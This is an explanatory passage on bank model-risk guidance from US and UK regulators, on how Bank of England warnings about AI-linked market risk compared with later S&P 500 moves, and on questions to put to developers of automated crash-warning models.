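In the United States, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank regulators on 17 April, replaced guidance from 2011. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It describes sound practice as follows:

- Banks test a model before first use, or limit its use if they need it urgently.
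- They give more scrutiny to models that affect large sums or important decisions.
- Independent experts with enough authority to force changes challenge the model's assumptions.
- Staff compare its output with what later happened, and adjust, recalibrate or rebuild it if performance deteriorates.
- Banks apply the same principles to models they buy, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.
- They consider whether several models share data or assumptions and could therefore fail together.

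The guidance is not enforceable, and regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. It covers a crash classifier built from boosted trees, but it excludes generative AI and AI agents, such as a language model that searches the news to explain the classifier's alarms. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the regulator of US national banks, announced that the agencies would soon ask for information on banks' use of AI. That request was still planned in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

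The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published *Model risk management principles for banks* in 2023. The document sets expectations for banks that have permission to calculate capital requirements with their own models. Its five principles cover model identification, governance, development and use, independent validation, and ways to limit the damage from errors.

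These practices can catch coding errors, poor data and unsuitable uses. They are less effective at detecting a drop in the hit rate, because comparing alarms with outcomes could take the 15 years calculated above. A bank could therefore follow all the guidance and still rely on a crash model that had stopped working. The guidance does not cover hedge funds, which may sell on the same signals.

### How recent warnings fared

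In October 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said the risk of a sharp market correction had increased. The S&P 500 closed at about 6,754 on the day of that warning. Several more followed in 2026:

- In July, according to The News International's *Bank of England warns AI poses growing threat to financial stability* (2026), the Bank added AI to its existing concerns about high share prices and debt.
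- Dina (2026), in *‘Not everybody always wins’*, reported on 1 October that its governor, Andrew Bailey, had warned of market shocks from AI.
- On 3 November, Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026) reported that the committee saw a higher chance of linked shocks.
- On 26 November, the Bank said the scale of borrowing for AI was making the financial system more vulnerable. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) gives its estimate that large technology firms would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026.

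| Warning reported | What the S&P 500 did next |
|---|---|
| 8 October 2025 | 2% higher at its close on 20 November 2026; 10% higher on 1 December 2026 |
| 7 July 2026 | Reached record highs in August and October before the November fall |
| 1 October 2026 | Reached a record within days; 11.6% below its October peak on 20 November |
| 3 November 2026 | 9% lower on 20 November; 2% lower on 1 December |
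| 26 November 2026 | 3% higher on 1 December |

When warnings come every few weeks, any fall will come soon after one of them, so the apparent success of the 3 November warning is weak evidence of foresight. An investor who sold after the 2025 warning and bought back at the close on 20 November 2026 would still have missed a gain. Nor can anyone score a statement that risk has increased, because it has no probability or deadline.

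The Bank was warning about vulnerability, and its actions are more consistent with that than with a forecast of an imminent crash. In November the committee kept the capital buffer at 2%. It also kept a 13% capital benchmark for major banks while planning to lower some minimum requirements, according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026). The November fall and the partial recovery by 1 December are equally weak evidence for and against the Bank's concerns, respectively.

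### Questions to ask about a warning system

Before relying on an automated crash warning, a user should ask its developer:

1. What exactly counts as a crash, within how many days, and did you fix that definition before seeing any results?
2. How many separate crashes are in the test, and what is the lowest hit rate consistent with that record?
3. How many inputs, crash labels, thresholds and models did you try before choosing this version?
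4. How many alarms should I expect in an ordinary year?
5. How well does a simple measure of recent volatility do on the same test?
6. Have you published time-stamped forecasts, including the ones that failed?
7. How accurate were the forecasts in the first weeks after past breaks, as opposed to the average over several years?
8. If the hit rate halved tomorrow, what would reveal it, and how long would that take?
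9. Who else uses this model or similar data, and what would selling cost if all of them acted at once?

Users also need to work out for themselves how they will respond to an alarm, what that response would cost if the alarm is false, and who has the authority to overrule the system or switch it off.
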